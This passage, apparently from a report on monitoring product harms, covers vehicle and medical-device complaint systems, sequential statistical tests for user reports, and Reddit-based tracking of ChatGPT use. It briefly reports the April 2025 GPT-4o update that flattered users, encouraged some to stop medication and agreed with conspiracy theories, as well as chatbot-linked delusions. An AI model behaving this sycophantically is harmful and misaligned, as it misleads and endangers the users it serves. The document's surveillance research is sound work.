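| MAUDE (Food and Drug Administration, FDA) | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals by law; doctors and patients voluntarily | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions involving medical devices |

Companies that sell consumer products also have a separate duty to tell the commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard.

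Congress authorised NHTSA's early-warning data in 2000, after a series of tyre failures revealed how much manufacturers knew that the agency did not.

### Firestone tyres

In the 1990s the tread on some Firestone tyres began to peel off at speed. Most reports of this concerned the Ford Explorer, a sport utility vehicle that could roll over when a tyre failed. Firestone had made about 47 million of these tyres by the end of 1999, and NHTSA had received 46 reports about them in nine years, according to testimony published by the House Committee on Commerce (2001). That is about one report per million tyres. NHTSA's head, Sue Bailey, told Congress that these reports had not justified an investigation, because any tyre can fail from wear or a road hazard.

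The companies had far more reports. By September 2000, Firestone had received about 1,800 claims for accidents or injuries, and Ford had roughly 1,100 owner complaints about tyre failures. No regulation required them to tell NHTSA about claims or lawsuits, and NHTSA apparently didn't ask. In 1999 Ford began replacing the tyres on Explorers in Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries. It didn't have to report the replacements either, because the rules covered only campaigns in the United States.

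Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, noticed the pattern in 1998. State Farm's claims staff phoned head office when a case looked unusual, often to ask whether there was already a recall. Boyden's office received one call about a Firestone ATX tyre in June and three in July. He then searched older records and found 21 cases, including two deaths; 14 of the cases involved Explorers. He emailed these findings to NHTSA on 22 July, and by December 1999 he had reported about 45 more cases to the agency.

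Boyden had only a fraction of the claims that Firestone had, and his colleagues did not have to call him. But calls from claims staff across the country went to one office, which recorded the product involved. Four calls in two months were enough to make him look for other cases.

An NHTSA employee reviewed the email and filed it. Bailey defended this decision by comparing 21 claims over about eight years with more than 40 million tyres. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, considered 21 claims "almost astronomical" because drivers so rarely complain about tyres. When his group campaigned against an earlier Firestone tyre, it received no more than 100 tyre complaints a year, compared with 15,000 about vehicles. Ditlow had the better argument, because dividing reports by tyres gives a harm rate only if people report every failure, and NHTSA didn't know what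 share they reported.

Privacy may have been another obstacle. State Farm removed its customers' names and vehicle numbers, and Boyden doubted that NHTSA had put the cases in its public database.

On 7 February 2000 KHOU, a Houston television station, broadcast a story about Firestone tyres. NHTSA had 90 complaints by 2 May, when it opened an investigation, and more than 300 by 9 August, when Firestone announced a recall. By 31 August it had 1,400, with reports of 88 deaths. Complaints rose this much because the publicity uncovered cases that people had never reported to the agency, not because the tyres had become that much more dangerous.

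It was impossible to tell from even 1,400 complaints whether the tyres, the low tyre pressure that Ford recommended, or the Explorer was at fault. Few complaints included the tyre's identification number, because it was on the inner side wall and drivers had to crawl under the car to read it. Production records helped to narrow down the cause. Firestone's factory in Decatur, Illinois, made 17 to 18 percent of the tyres but accounted for 57 percent of the tread separations in 1999. If those production shares also held for tyres on the road, a Decatur tyre was about six times as likely to separate as one from another factory. After an engineering analysis, NHTSA made an initial decision that certain Firestone tyres made before May 1998 had a safety defect.

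### The General Motors ignition switch

In the next major case, NHTSA had many of the manufacturer's records and still missed the defect. The ignition switch in several General Motors (GM) models could slip from "run" to "accessory" when the driver's knee brushed the keys, which shut off the engine and could keep the air bags from inflating in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and more than 110 deaths have since been linked to the switch, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

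Between 2003 and the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the affected vehicles, along with about 15,600 technical reports and 2,000 death and injury reports from GM. Many presumably concerned other faults. But some described the defect precisely, and NHTSA's contractors or GM had filed them under different headings:

| Record | What happened | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's complaint, September 2003 | The driver's knee hit the keys and the engine shut off, three times | "Unknown or Other" and a headlight switch |
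| GM employee's report, March 2005 | A knee hit the key holder and the car stalled on a highway | Engine and engine cooling |
| GM service bulletin, February 2007 | Drivers turned the key by accident and lost electrical systems | Steering |
| GM employee's report, May 2007 | A knee hit the key ring and the ignition turned off, several times | Electrical |

A count of reports by category would have shown one case in each of four categories. Manufacturers had 24 codes to cover vehicles that can have over 15,000 components. Owners filing complaints on NHTSA's website chose from 18 parts, and the employee who first read the complaints estimated that owners chose the wrong one 50 to 75 percent of the time.

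Reading the text of complaints worked better. In February 2007, Wisconsin police investigating a fatal crash of a Chevrolet Cobalt searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about ignition switches turning off in that model. A state trooper concluded in a report that the switch had probably kept the air bags from opening. GM sent this report to NHTSA under a code meaning that no listed component was involved. Two NHTSA employees reviewed it, and neither noted the connection between the switch and the air bags.

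That September an NHTSA employee proposed an investigation of air bags in the Cobalt and another GM model, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. Managers declined because they wrongly believed that unbelted drivers and crashes off the road explained the failures. An investigator had also found that the rate of air-bag complaints was similar to that of comparable cars.

The investigator's comparison used too broad a case definition. Air bags stay closed in crashes for many reasons, and often they are supposed to, so a few extra failures would hardly change the rate. A narrower definition, such as "the ignition was in the accessory position at the time of the crash", would have had a background rate close to zero, so even two or three cases would have been alarming. NHTSA could have applied this definition to the Wisconsin crash, because the car's data recorder had stored the ignition switch's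 position.

Staffing and software problems caused further delays. The employee assigned to monitor the air-bag problem left in 2008, and nobody took over. By 2014 a single person was sorting about 330 complaints a day, spending seconds on each and passing on about one in ten. In 2012 GM switched to a newer Word format that NHTSA's software couldn't read. Largely because of this, staff reviewed only one of 13 relevant air-bag reports before the recall.

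Compulsory reporting also depends on companies' honesty, and NHTSA had never inspected their records to check their early-warning reports, although it had the power to do so. One manufacturer, which the DOT Office of Inspector General does not name, left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid classifying an incident as a fire.

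### Tesla cars that brake for no reason

Complaints about automated driving features raise an additional problem, because an update can change how a car behaves after its owner has bought it. In 2021 and 2022 Tesla owners complained that their cars suddenly slowed on open roads while the driver-assistance system was in use. The press called this "phantom braking". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* (2022) gives the number of complaints to NHTSA before and after a *Washington Post* article in early February 2022:

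| Period | Complaints | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months up to about October 2021 | 34 | 0.05 |
| The following three months | 107 | 1.2 |
| Two weeks after the article | About 250 | 18 |

The jump after the article was almost certainly stimulated reporting, since the cars are unlikely to have suddenly become 15 times as prone to braking. The earlier rise, which was more than twentyfold, has several possible causes. Tesla had stopped using radar in mid-2021 and begun to rely on cameras alone, which could have caused more false alarms. But the number of cars had also grown, and the rise followed an October recall of Tesla's self-driving software over a similar fault, according to the *Post*'s article in the AI Incident Database. Owners may have learned from the recall what to call the problem and where to report it.

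NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking on 16 February 2022. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cited 354 complaints and no crashes. KING 5, a Seattle television station, reported that NHTSA had 758 complaints three months later.

An investigation lets NHTSA collect information that complaint forms cannot. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for the software version installed at the time of each incident, the car's speed before and after braking, and any video. It also asked for braking data on 148 recorded events that Tesla had already classified as false positives. The request covered every car of the relevant models, including those without complaints, and included each car's latest mileage. Investigators could therefore compare software versions and estimate how often the problem occurred per mile. Refusing to answer could have cost Tesla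 up to $27,168 a day for each violation.

When NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, it had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had received 25,731, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The total without duplicates was 25,900, so Tesla already had most of the cases owners had reported to the agency. The same summary lists 3,547 unique vehicle numbers, which suggests many owners complained more than once.

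NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data were consistent with a link between the braking and the switch from radar to cameras. It closed the case because the cars typically slowed by only 10 to 20 miles per hour, stayed in their lanes and had caused no collisions that it could identify, but it did not rule out a defect. Tesla had released updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The updates may well have worked, but drivers may also have stopped reporting the problem or using the feature. One Pennsylvania owner told reporters he had stopped using cruise control.

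The finding of no collisions is hard to reconcile with a crash in Missouri. KING 5 reported that a 74-year-old man died in February 2022 when another vehicle hit his Tesla Model 3 from behind. According to police reports, the car had unexpectedly slowed from 61 to 12 miles per hour on an interstate. The car may have been too old for the investigation, which covered only the 2021 and 2022 model years, or something else may have made it brake. Finding out would require a detailed examination of the crash.

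### Compulsory reports of automated-driving crashes

Under a standing order first issued in 2021, NHTSA requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so it no longer relies on owners to report these crashes. The order covers systems that do all the driving, at least under some conditions, and "Level 2" systems such as Tesla's, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. Companies must report a crash they learn about from a customer, a lawsuit or the news, even if they haven't verified it.

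NHTSA relaxed the rules in 2025. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June, gives companies five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. The previous deadline was one day, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. Companies must report less serious crashes monthly, and only for cars that drive themselves. The amendment introduced a $1,000 threshold for property damage, with exceptions such as crashes involving no other vehicle. A company with no crashes no longer has to file a monthly report confirming this, and when several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, usually only one must report.

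These changes save work and should reduce duplicates, but they make crash counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. If a robotaxi company has ten crashes a month and four fall below the new threshold, its reported count drops by 40 percent with no improvement in safety. In a 2026 filing, NHTSA still treats the third amendment as the current version, and the amendment's reporting duties last until April 2028 unless the agency changes them.

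The reports have prompted at least one large investigation. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which was available on an estimated 2.4 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA suspected that the system failed to detect when its view had deteriorated and to warn the driver.

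Counts from the standing order are a poor guide to which company is safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. Companies whose cars automatically transmit crash data may also report more crashes than those that wait for customers to call. And because the order covers any crash in which the system was recently active, the counts include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault. Companies are legally required to file these reports, as they are with California's collision reports, so the records avoid the bias of news coverage, but they don't establish what caused a crash. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the description of the crash confidential, and outsiders need both to look for a faulty update.

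The order does not require companies to report dangerous driving, such as speeding past a school, when no crash occurs. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis sped in school zones, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petitioner supplied three links to videos. The fleet had only about 1,000 vehicles.

### Medical devices that use AI

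Manufacturers must report serious injuries involving medical devices to the FDA, which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. Most devices have an identifier, and the FDA can demand more information. Reuters has investigated reports about an AI-equipped surgical navigation system, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient. Reports like these can justify an investigation, but they rarely show whether the AI caused an injury. Surgery can go wrong without AI, and a report may omit whether the AI function was on or whether the surgeon relied on it.

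If injury reports rise after a company adds AI to an existing device, surgeons may be using the device more often or reporting more of the injuries. The FDA's MAUDE database can't show whether the AI is responsible, because it doesn't record how many operations went well. To find out, hospitals would have to count operations with and without the AI function and compare the injury rates among similar patients.

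Diffuse harms from diagnostic software may never appear in MAUDE. If a program misses slightly more tumours than the doctors it replaced, it may not occur to anyone to report the software when a missed tumour is found a year later.

### What is missing for chatbots

General-purpose chatbots fit poorly into these systems. They have nothing to do with road safety, and they usually don't count as medical devices because their makers don't sell them for diagnosis or treatment. The law that the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces was written mainly for physical goods, so the commission's authority over standalone software is doubtful.

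A user who complains about a chatbot may know its name but not which model produced the reply. The company can often look up the model, much as NHTSA can look up a car, but whoever reads the complaint must first find the conversation. A complaint form could ask for a conversation number and permission to retrieve the record. Permission is important because a conversation can be far more private than an insurance claim about a tyre.

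Chatbot companies also have no general duty to send a regulator quarterly counts of complaints and injury claims, although some newer AI laws require reports of certain incidents. This may be the most serious gap. Tesla had about 22 complaints for every one that reached NHTSA, even though the agency has a well-known complaint system. If chatbot users also complain mainly to the company, a regulator that relies on complaints sent directly to it will see very few. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as one possible threshold for deciding which AI companies a rule should cover. Such a threshold would suit diffuse harms, which produce many cases only when a product has many users.

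The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, takes complaints about almost any business, including chatbot companies. If ten parents told the FTC that the same chatbot had encouraged a child to self-harm, it would have good reason to investigate. But the complaints alone would not show how common such harm was among the chatbot's users or whether the chatbot caused it.

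The FTC can demand data from companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such an order can obtain records that no complainant has, but the agency must first decide what to ask for. NHTSA asked Tesla about 148 specific braking events because Tesla had already identified them as errors. A chatbot company that has never searched its conversations for a particular harm has no such list to provide.

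## User reports and public posts tested as they arrive

In the third week of April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began to complain online that it flattered them. The model encouraged some people to stop taking their medication and agreed with others' conspiracy theories (Dai, Raji and colleagues, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, 2026). So many users posted examples on Twitter that OpenAI noticed, and it had withdrawn the update by 29 April.

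The flattery was unusually easy to spot because it seemed to affect everyone, one example was enough to demonstrate it, and many of the examples were funny. None of this is true of an error that affects only speakers of one language or only people who take a certain medicine. Dai and colleagues compare the flattery with Reddit accounts from about the same time of people who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. National publications covered these cases, but OpenAI announced no comparably quick change. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter roughly showed how many people had the problem, while a Reddit thread or a magazine feature focuses on one person's story. That may be part of the explanation, but OpenAI could also fix the flattery by bringing back the old model, and there was no such simple fix for the delusions.

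### Reports about a single system

Dai and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting* as a way to find faults that do not go viral. People report bad experiences with one AI system, and an administrator combines the reports over time and decides what pattern in them would lead to action, and what that action would be.

A hospital could test reports as they arrive for an AI tool that writes up doctors' appointments. Clinicians would send in the tool's draft, their corrections and a short comment. A clinician who corrected one mistake about a medicine that a patient takes on a schedule probably wouldn't think it was important. If the reports showed that the tool often made such mistakes, the hospital would warn its staff and tell the company.

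The AI Incident Database does not meet this definition, because its entries are mostly news events about many different systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, comes closer. It collects complaints about banks and passes each one to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from such patterns.

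Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had more success with a study of YouTube in 2020 and 2021. Volunteers installed a browser extension and reported videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. No single volunteer could have discovered the language difference. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

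### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Anyone who runs a reporting system will want to check for patterns often, because people may be getting hurt in the meantime. But an ordinary statistical test is designed for one look at a finished dataset. If an analyst takes a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and repeats it each month on all the reports so far, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten months is about 19 percent. If the analyst never stops checking, a false alarm is certain eventually.

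Random counts drift up and down, so each time an analyst checks them, there is another chance of seeing a large excess that is only noise. The analyst raises the alarm at the first one, even if the next month's reports would have cancelled it out.

Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) describe a common remedy in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*. The US Food and Drug Administration often uses it for medicines and vaccines. Before monitoring begins, the analyst decides how many times to test the data and estimates how much data there will be each time. The analyst then uses these numbers to set a stricter threshold, which keeps the chance of a false alarm across all the tests at 5 percent. This suits a vaccine campaign with a known schedule better than a public reporting system for a chatbot, where nobody knows how many reports will arrive or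 when to stop testing.

### A test that works like a bet

Jessica Dai of the University of California, Berkeley, is also the first author of an earlier paper that avoids this planning. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, use a sequential test that an analyst can check after every report, for as long as reports keep coming. It asks whether one group of users files more than its share of the reports:

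group's share of reports > β × group's share of users

The analyst chooses β, which sets how large an excess must be to count. If people over 65 make up 10 percent of a chatbot's users and β is 2, the test checks whether they file more than 20 percent of the reports about a problem such as dangerous medical advice.

The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, before each report arrives, that it will come from someone over 65. After the report, the analyst multiplies the stake by

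1 + λ × (*x* − 0.2)

where *x* is 1 if the report came from someone over 65 and 0 if it did not, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. With λ at 1, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group files exactly 20 percent of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the group files less than that, the analyst loses money on average. The stake can therefore grow large only through luck or because the group really does file more than 20 percent.

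Seven reports might go like this:

| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From someone over 65? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stake afterwards | 0.80 | 1.44 | 2.59 | 2.07 | 3.73 | 6.72 | 12.09 |

A gambler who brings 1 to a fair game has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10. If more than one gambler in ten reached 10 and went home, gamblers would on average leave with more than they brought, which cannot happen in a fair game. An analyst who raises an alarm when the stake reaches 10 therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how many reports arrive. In the table, the stake reaches 10 at the seventh report.

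In the real test, λ starts at 0 and the software adjusts it after each report, betting more when the group keeps appearing and less when it does not. How long the test takes depends mostly on how far the group's share of reports is above the limit. If people over 65 filed 40 percent of reports, a well-chosen bet would typically reach 10 after about 23 reports. At 30 percent, it would take about 80.

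An analyst who watches many groups at once needs a higher limit, because each group adds another chance of a false alarm. For 29 groups, the limit rises from 10 to 290. But the stake grows by multiplication, so the group that files 40 percent of reports would reach 290 after about 56 reports, less than three times as many as it would need to reach 10.

### From a share of reports to a difference in risk

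A group can file too many reports because it suffers more harm or because it reports harm more readily. Dai and colleagues separate the two:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the average for all users. Relative reporting is the number of reports the group files per harmful event, also divided by the average for all users. If a group makes up 20 percent of users and files 35 percent of reports, its share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users. If no group reports more than 25 percent more readily than average, the group's relative risk must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, which means its members suffer the harm at least 40 percent more often than the average user.

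The 25 percent is an assumption that nobody can check from the reports alone. If the group reports 75 percent more readily than average, there may be no extra harm. Reporting of severe allergic reactions differed almost sixfold between ordinary and pandemic flu vaccines, which gives some reason for caution, although that comparison is between vaccines rather than groups of patients.

Like disproportionality ratios, the test cannot detect a harm that increases equally for everyone, because each group's share of reports would stay the same.

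The test can also use groups other than age groups or sexes. Dai and colleagues suggest it could look for a faulty batch of a medicine. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a model version or a language, and this may be the test's most promising use for AI. The analyst would need to know each version's or language's share of conversations, but not the total number, which companies may be less willing to reveal.

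The test also detects a problem sooner in a larger group than in a smaller one when both file the same multiple of their expected share of reports. A fault that affects a few thousand speakers of a minority language could take a very long time to detect.

### Trials on vaccine reports and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age, sex, or both, and estimated each group's share of vaccinated people from national figures. They set β at 2 and the chance of any false alarm at 10 percent. With the reports in their original order, the betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β at 3, it flagged the men aged 18 to 29 after 80 reports, on 5 April.

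In early 2021, doctors were publishing individual cases of myocarditis, and only later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. The test might therefore have produced a result sooner, though the figure of 61 is partly due to chance. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the test flagged a group by the hundredth report in only about 80 of them.

A bigger caveat is that they chose myocarditis with hindsight. They suggest that an administrator could have learned what to watch for from the published cases. In that case the test would have shown who was most at risk, but only after doctors had noticed that something was wrong.

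An administrator without such a tip could watch every symptom at once. For 1,000 symptoms and 29 groups, the limit would rise from 290 to 290,000, which would take only a little over twice as many reports to reach. Interpreting the alarms would be harder, because the test compares a group's share of reports with its share of vaccinated people and makes no allowance for background rates that differ between groups. Reports of heart attacks would probably set off an alarm for older men, who have more heart attacks with or without a vaccine. Young men also get myocarditis more often than most people even without the vaccine, so other studies were needed to show that the vaccine was responsible for the myocarditis alarm.

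The second trial concerned mortgages. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in American loan approvals in 2019, even after they accounted for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues took that year's records for three of the largest lenders, about 183,000 applicants, and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined the harm as a refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. No scheme for reporting such refusals existed, so they simulated three patterns of reporting. These are the average results of the betting-style test over 100 random orders:

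| Who reports | Reports before first alarm (β = 1.2) | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm (β = 1.8) | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone whose application the lender refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

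The groups that the test flagged had suffered more unjustified refusals, even in the bottom row, where most reports came from people the lender had some reason to turn down. With those reports, the test raised an alarm earlier, but at the higher setting it flagged a less severely harmed group. In one such case, with β at 1.6, a faster but less rigorous test did worse, flagging groups whose risk was on average only 5 percent above normal.

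The simulation also shows how much reporting can vary between groups. Even when every refused applicant filed a report, one group filed 2.3 times as many reports per unjustified refusal as the average, because more of its members had been refused for other reasons. For 95 percent of groups, the figure was 1.5 or less. Both 2.3 and 1.5 exceed the 1.25 in the worked example, so an analyst who assumed 1.25 would have overestimated the harm to some groups.

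There could also be too few reports. The simulated applicants reported with probabilities between 10 and 100 percent, depending on their finances and the scenario. If only 2 percent of the 183,000 applicants had reported, there would have been 3,660 reports in the year, which is more than enough for an alarm with β at 1.2 but not enough with β at 1.8.

### Errors that more data will not remove

A sequential test limits only the false alarms that come from chance. If one group reports more readily than another, collecting more reports strengthens the apparent evidence for a wrong conclusion.

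Schuemie and colleagues measured this kind of error in medical records from the 2009–10 swine flu vaccination campaign. They picked 93 conditions that the vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe, and checked whether their methods found an increase. One method, which compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, often found one. Comparing the same people at different times worked much better. In these data, correcting for such errors made a bigger difference than correcting for repeated looks at the data.

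A reporting system for chatbots could use the same idea. An hour-long outage for all users should affect each age group roughly in proportion to its use. A group that filed twice its share of complaints about the outage would probably also be more likely to complain about other things, and the analyst could adjust for that. The adjustment would be imperfect, since someone who readily complains about an outage may be too embarrassed to report a delusion.

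### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Many people publicly describe their experiences with chatbots unasked. For *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. Their software sorted the posts into 128 recurring topics without any instructions about what to look for. A language model named the topics and then labelled each post. The researchers set aside topics that were too generic, too rare, or about images and product releases, which left 86.

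Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7 percent of the total in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to ChatGPT rose from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards around the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

This timing does not prove that GPT-4o was the cause, and Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim. They fitted each trend with a line that could bend only on the dates of 12 major releases, so a change two weeks earlier would probably have been assigned to GPT-4o's release date. ChatGPT's memory feature, which could plausibly make people feel closer to it, came out on 29 April, two weeks before GPT-4o. When they repeated the analysis on 100 random resamples of the posts, the therapy trend bent at the GPT-4o release in 79 and the attachment trend in 63. This is reasonably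 good evidence of a change around that time, but not of its exact date.

A rise in the number of these posts does not necessarily mean more harm, since a fifth of those about therapy also described how ChatGPT had helped the user.

The forum did show how much emotional support and attachment mattered to users. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in the following week users wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the new version, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 of these posts, or 30 percent, involved emotional support or attachment, although OpenAI's researchers estimated that such uses made up about 2 percent of messages. Message counts alone would have been a poor guide to how users would react.

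### What alerts the method would have raised

Dai and colleagues then asked whether anyone could have noticed the rise as it happened. They replayed the three years with a method called PuLSE, which, on each date, uses only the posts available by then.

PuLSE learns 64 topics from the first 16 weeks of posts. A sequential test checks whether these topics still describe new posts well, and the software learns a new list if the error grows by more than 5 percent. It did so in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. A person chooses which topics to watch, and a betting-style test checks whether each one has become more than 5 percent more common than before monitoring began.

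The published alert dates depend on how many topics the analyst watches at once:

| Topic | Topic list in use | Watching 1 topic | Watching 3 | Watching all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on AI as a therapist or confidant | April 2024 | 20 Oct 2024 | 29 Oct 2024 | 17 Dec 2024 |
| Gratitude towards ChatGPT | September 2023 | 25 Oct 2024 | 12 Nov 2024 | 5 Jan 2025 |
| Medical and psychological advice | September 2023 | 19 Dec 2024 | 19 Feb 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
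| AI consciousness | September 2023 | 1 Feb 2025 | 27 Feb 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
| Spirituality and metaphysics | April 2024 | 8 Mar 2025 | 11 Apr 2025 | 29 May 2025 |

Dai and colleagues emphasise the alert on 29 October 2024, which an analyst would have received by watching three topics. An analyst watching all 64 would have waited until 17 December, still four months before the flattery episode.

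The choice of topics mattered more than their number. Dai and colleagues picked the therapy topics by hand, after they knew the outcome. The first list, from March 2023, already had a topic about using ChatGPT as a therapist, yet tests based on it never raised an alert, probably because it described later posts badly. An analyst who kept to the September 2023 list and chose "medical and psychological advice" would have had no alert before December 2024, and perhaps none until the end of May 2025.

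It is also unclear how many other alerts the analyst would have had to review. Dai and colleagues give dates for only these five topics, and all five raised alerts. Their analysis of the full three years suggests many more, because about 16 of its 86 topics became significantly more common, including error messages and lost conversations. Most such alerts would be correct, in that people really were posting more about the topic, but somebody would still have to decide which changes could involve harm. Gratitude towards ChatGPT raised an alert within days or weeks of the one for therapy, and Dai and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought it important at the time. In hindsight, it might have been a clue that people were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

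An alert in October 2024 would also have followed an earlier warning from OpenAI. Its safety document for GPT-4o, published that August, had a short section on users who might come to rely on the model emotionally. *The Washington Post* covered the use of chatbots for therapy on 25 October. A year later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been following such use "for the past year or so". Outsiders lacked evidence that such use was growing, which PuLSE could have supplied.

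### Who posts and who stays silent

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so posts on the forum are weak evidence of how common a problem is among all ChatGPT users. But a small group of enthusiasts does not seem to drive the trends. About half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before, and only 32 users posted more than 50 times in three years.

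Another difficulty is that people post about what they find new or upsetting. Posts about programming fell from 5.0 percent of the total to 1.6 percent, but it is very unlikely that programmers had stopped using ChatGPT. They probably found it less remarkable or moved to specialised forums. Similarly, if users came to regard emotional dependence on chatbots as normal, posts about it might become rarer even as the dependence spread.

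The people worst affected may not post or report. Some may have died, and people with delusions usually do not believe that anything is wrong. Dai and colleagues suggest that a reporting system could accept reports from users' friends and families, which would help in these cases, but the analyst would then have to recognise when a user and a relative had reported the same events.

### Coordinated reporting

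Online crowds sometimes flood a product with bad reviews to punish the company that makes it, and they could do the same to a reporting system. Dai and colleagues call this a serious concern, but they do not measure how often it happens or how much damage it does.

The betting-style test looks vulnerable to campaigns of false reports. In the example of users over 65, with the bet at its full size, four false reports in a row would raise the stake from 1 to more than 10. With 29 groups and a limit of 290 on the stake, it would take ten false reports in a row to reach the limit. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the group's chance of filing the next report stays at or below the limit set for that chance. A campaign of false reports breaks that condition, and a sincere campaign could too. If a charity for older people asked its members to send in their experiences, the test might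 raise an alarm even though every report was true and older users were no worse off than anyone else.

A campaign could also hide a harm. Ten false reports from younger users would cut the stake by almost 90 percent and delay a justified alarm. A company's supporters might submit such reports as readily as its critics would submit false ones to trigger an alarm.

An administrator could make both kinds of manipulation harder by accepting only one report per account and asking for a copy of the conversation. Checking a random sample of reports would help estimate how many are false. But each extra step discourages honest people from reporting, especially about private matters. Dai and colleagues suggest that people might be more willing to report a problem if they could see that others had it too. If so, publishing interim results would uncover more cases, but it would also produce stimulated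 reporting.

### Who should run the system

An AI company is best placed to act on reports about its own product. It knows when it changed the model, it can look up the conversation, and it can withdraw an update within days, as OpenAI did. But it can also define the system's scope so narrowly that it excludes awkward reports, or keep the results to itself.

An organisation that buys the product, such as a hospital, has less information but a clearer interest in finding faults. It can change how its staff use the tool and threaten to switch suppliers. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that is already studying doctors' feedback on an AI note-taking tool. This would work poorly for a consumer chatbot, because most of its users have no such organisation acting for them.

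A regulator or charity could be more independent, but it would depend on the company for basic facts such as the dates of updates. It would also need steady funding, because a reporting system that closes after two years is of little use for harms that emerge slowly. FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-share drivers, has helped drivers to organise and has influenced legislation. UberCheats, a browser extension that Dai and colleagues mention as a much-praised outside audit, no longer exists.

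For consumer chatbots, it seems best to divide the work between an outside body and the company. The outside body would receive the reports, run the tests and publish the results. The company would have to supply the dates of its updates and each version's share of use, and to respond publicly when a test raised an alarm. Without the usage shares, the outside body could not tell whether a new version was drawing more complaints than its level of use would explain.

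## Conversation records held by AI companies

The sources discussed so far include a harm only if somebody notices and reports it. AI companies have the conversations themselves, including those in which nothing went wrong, so they can count the harmful ones and divide by the total. If ten million people ask a chatbot about medicines in a month and it gives 50 of them a dangerous dose, perhaps none of the 50 will complain, but the company may still have all ten million conversations.

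Someone has to search conversation records to find the harms in them. In 2025, when some ChatGPT users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, and did not see how common disturbing conversations were.

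### Classifiers and clusters

A classifier is a model that checks whether a conversation fits a definition. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs one on Claude.ai to flag possible suicidal thoughts and fiction about suicide or self-harm. Users see a banner with helplines when it flags their conversation. A classifier can check every conversation, but only for harms that somebody has already defined.

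Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns that nobody has defined. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

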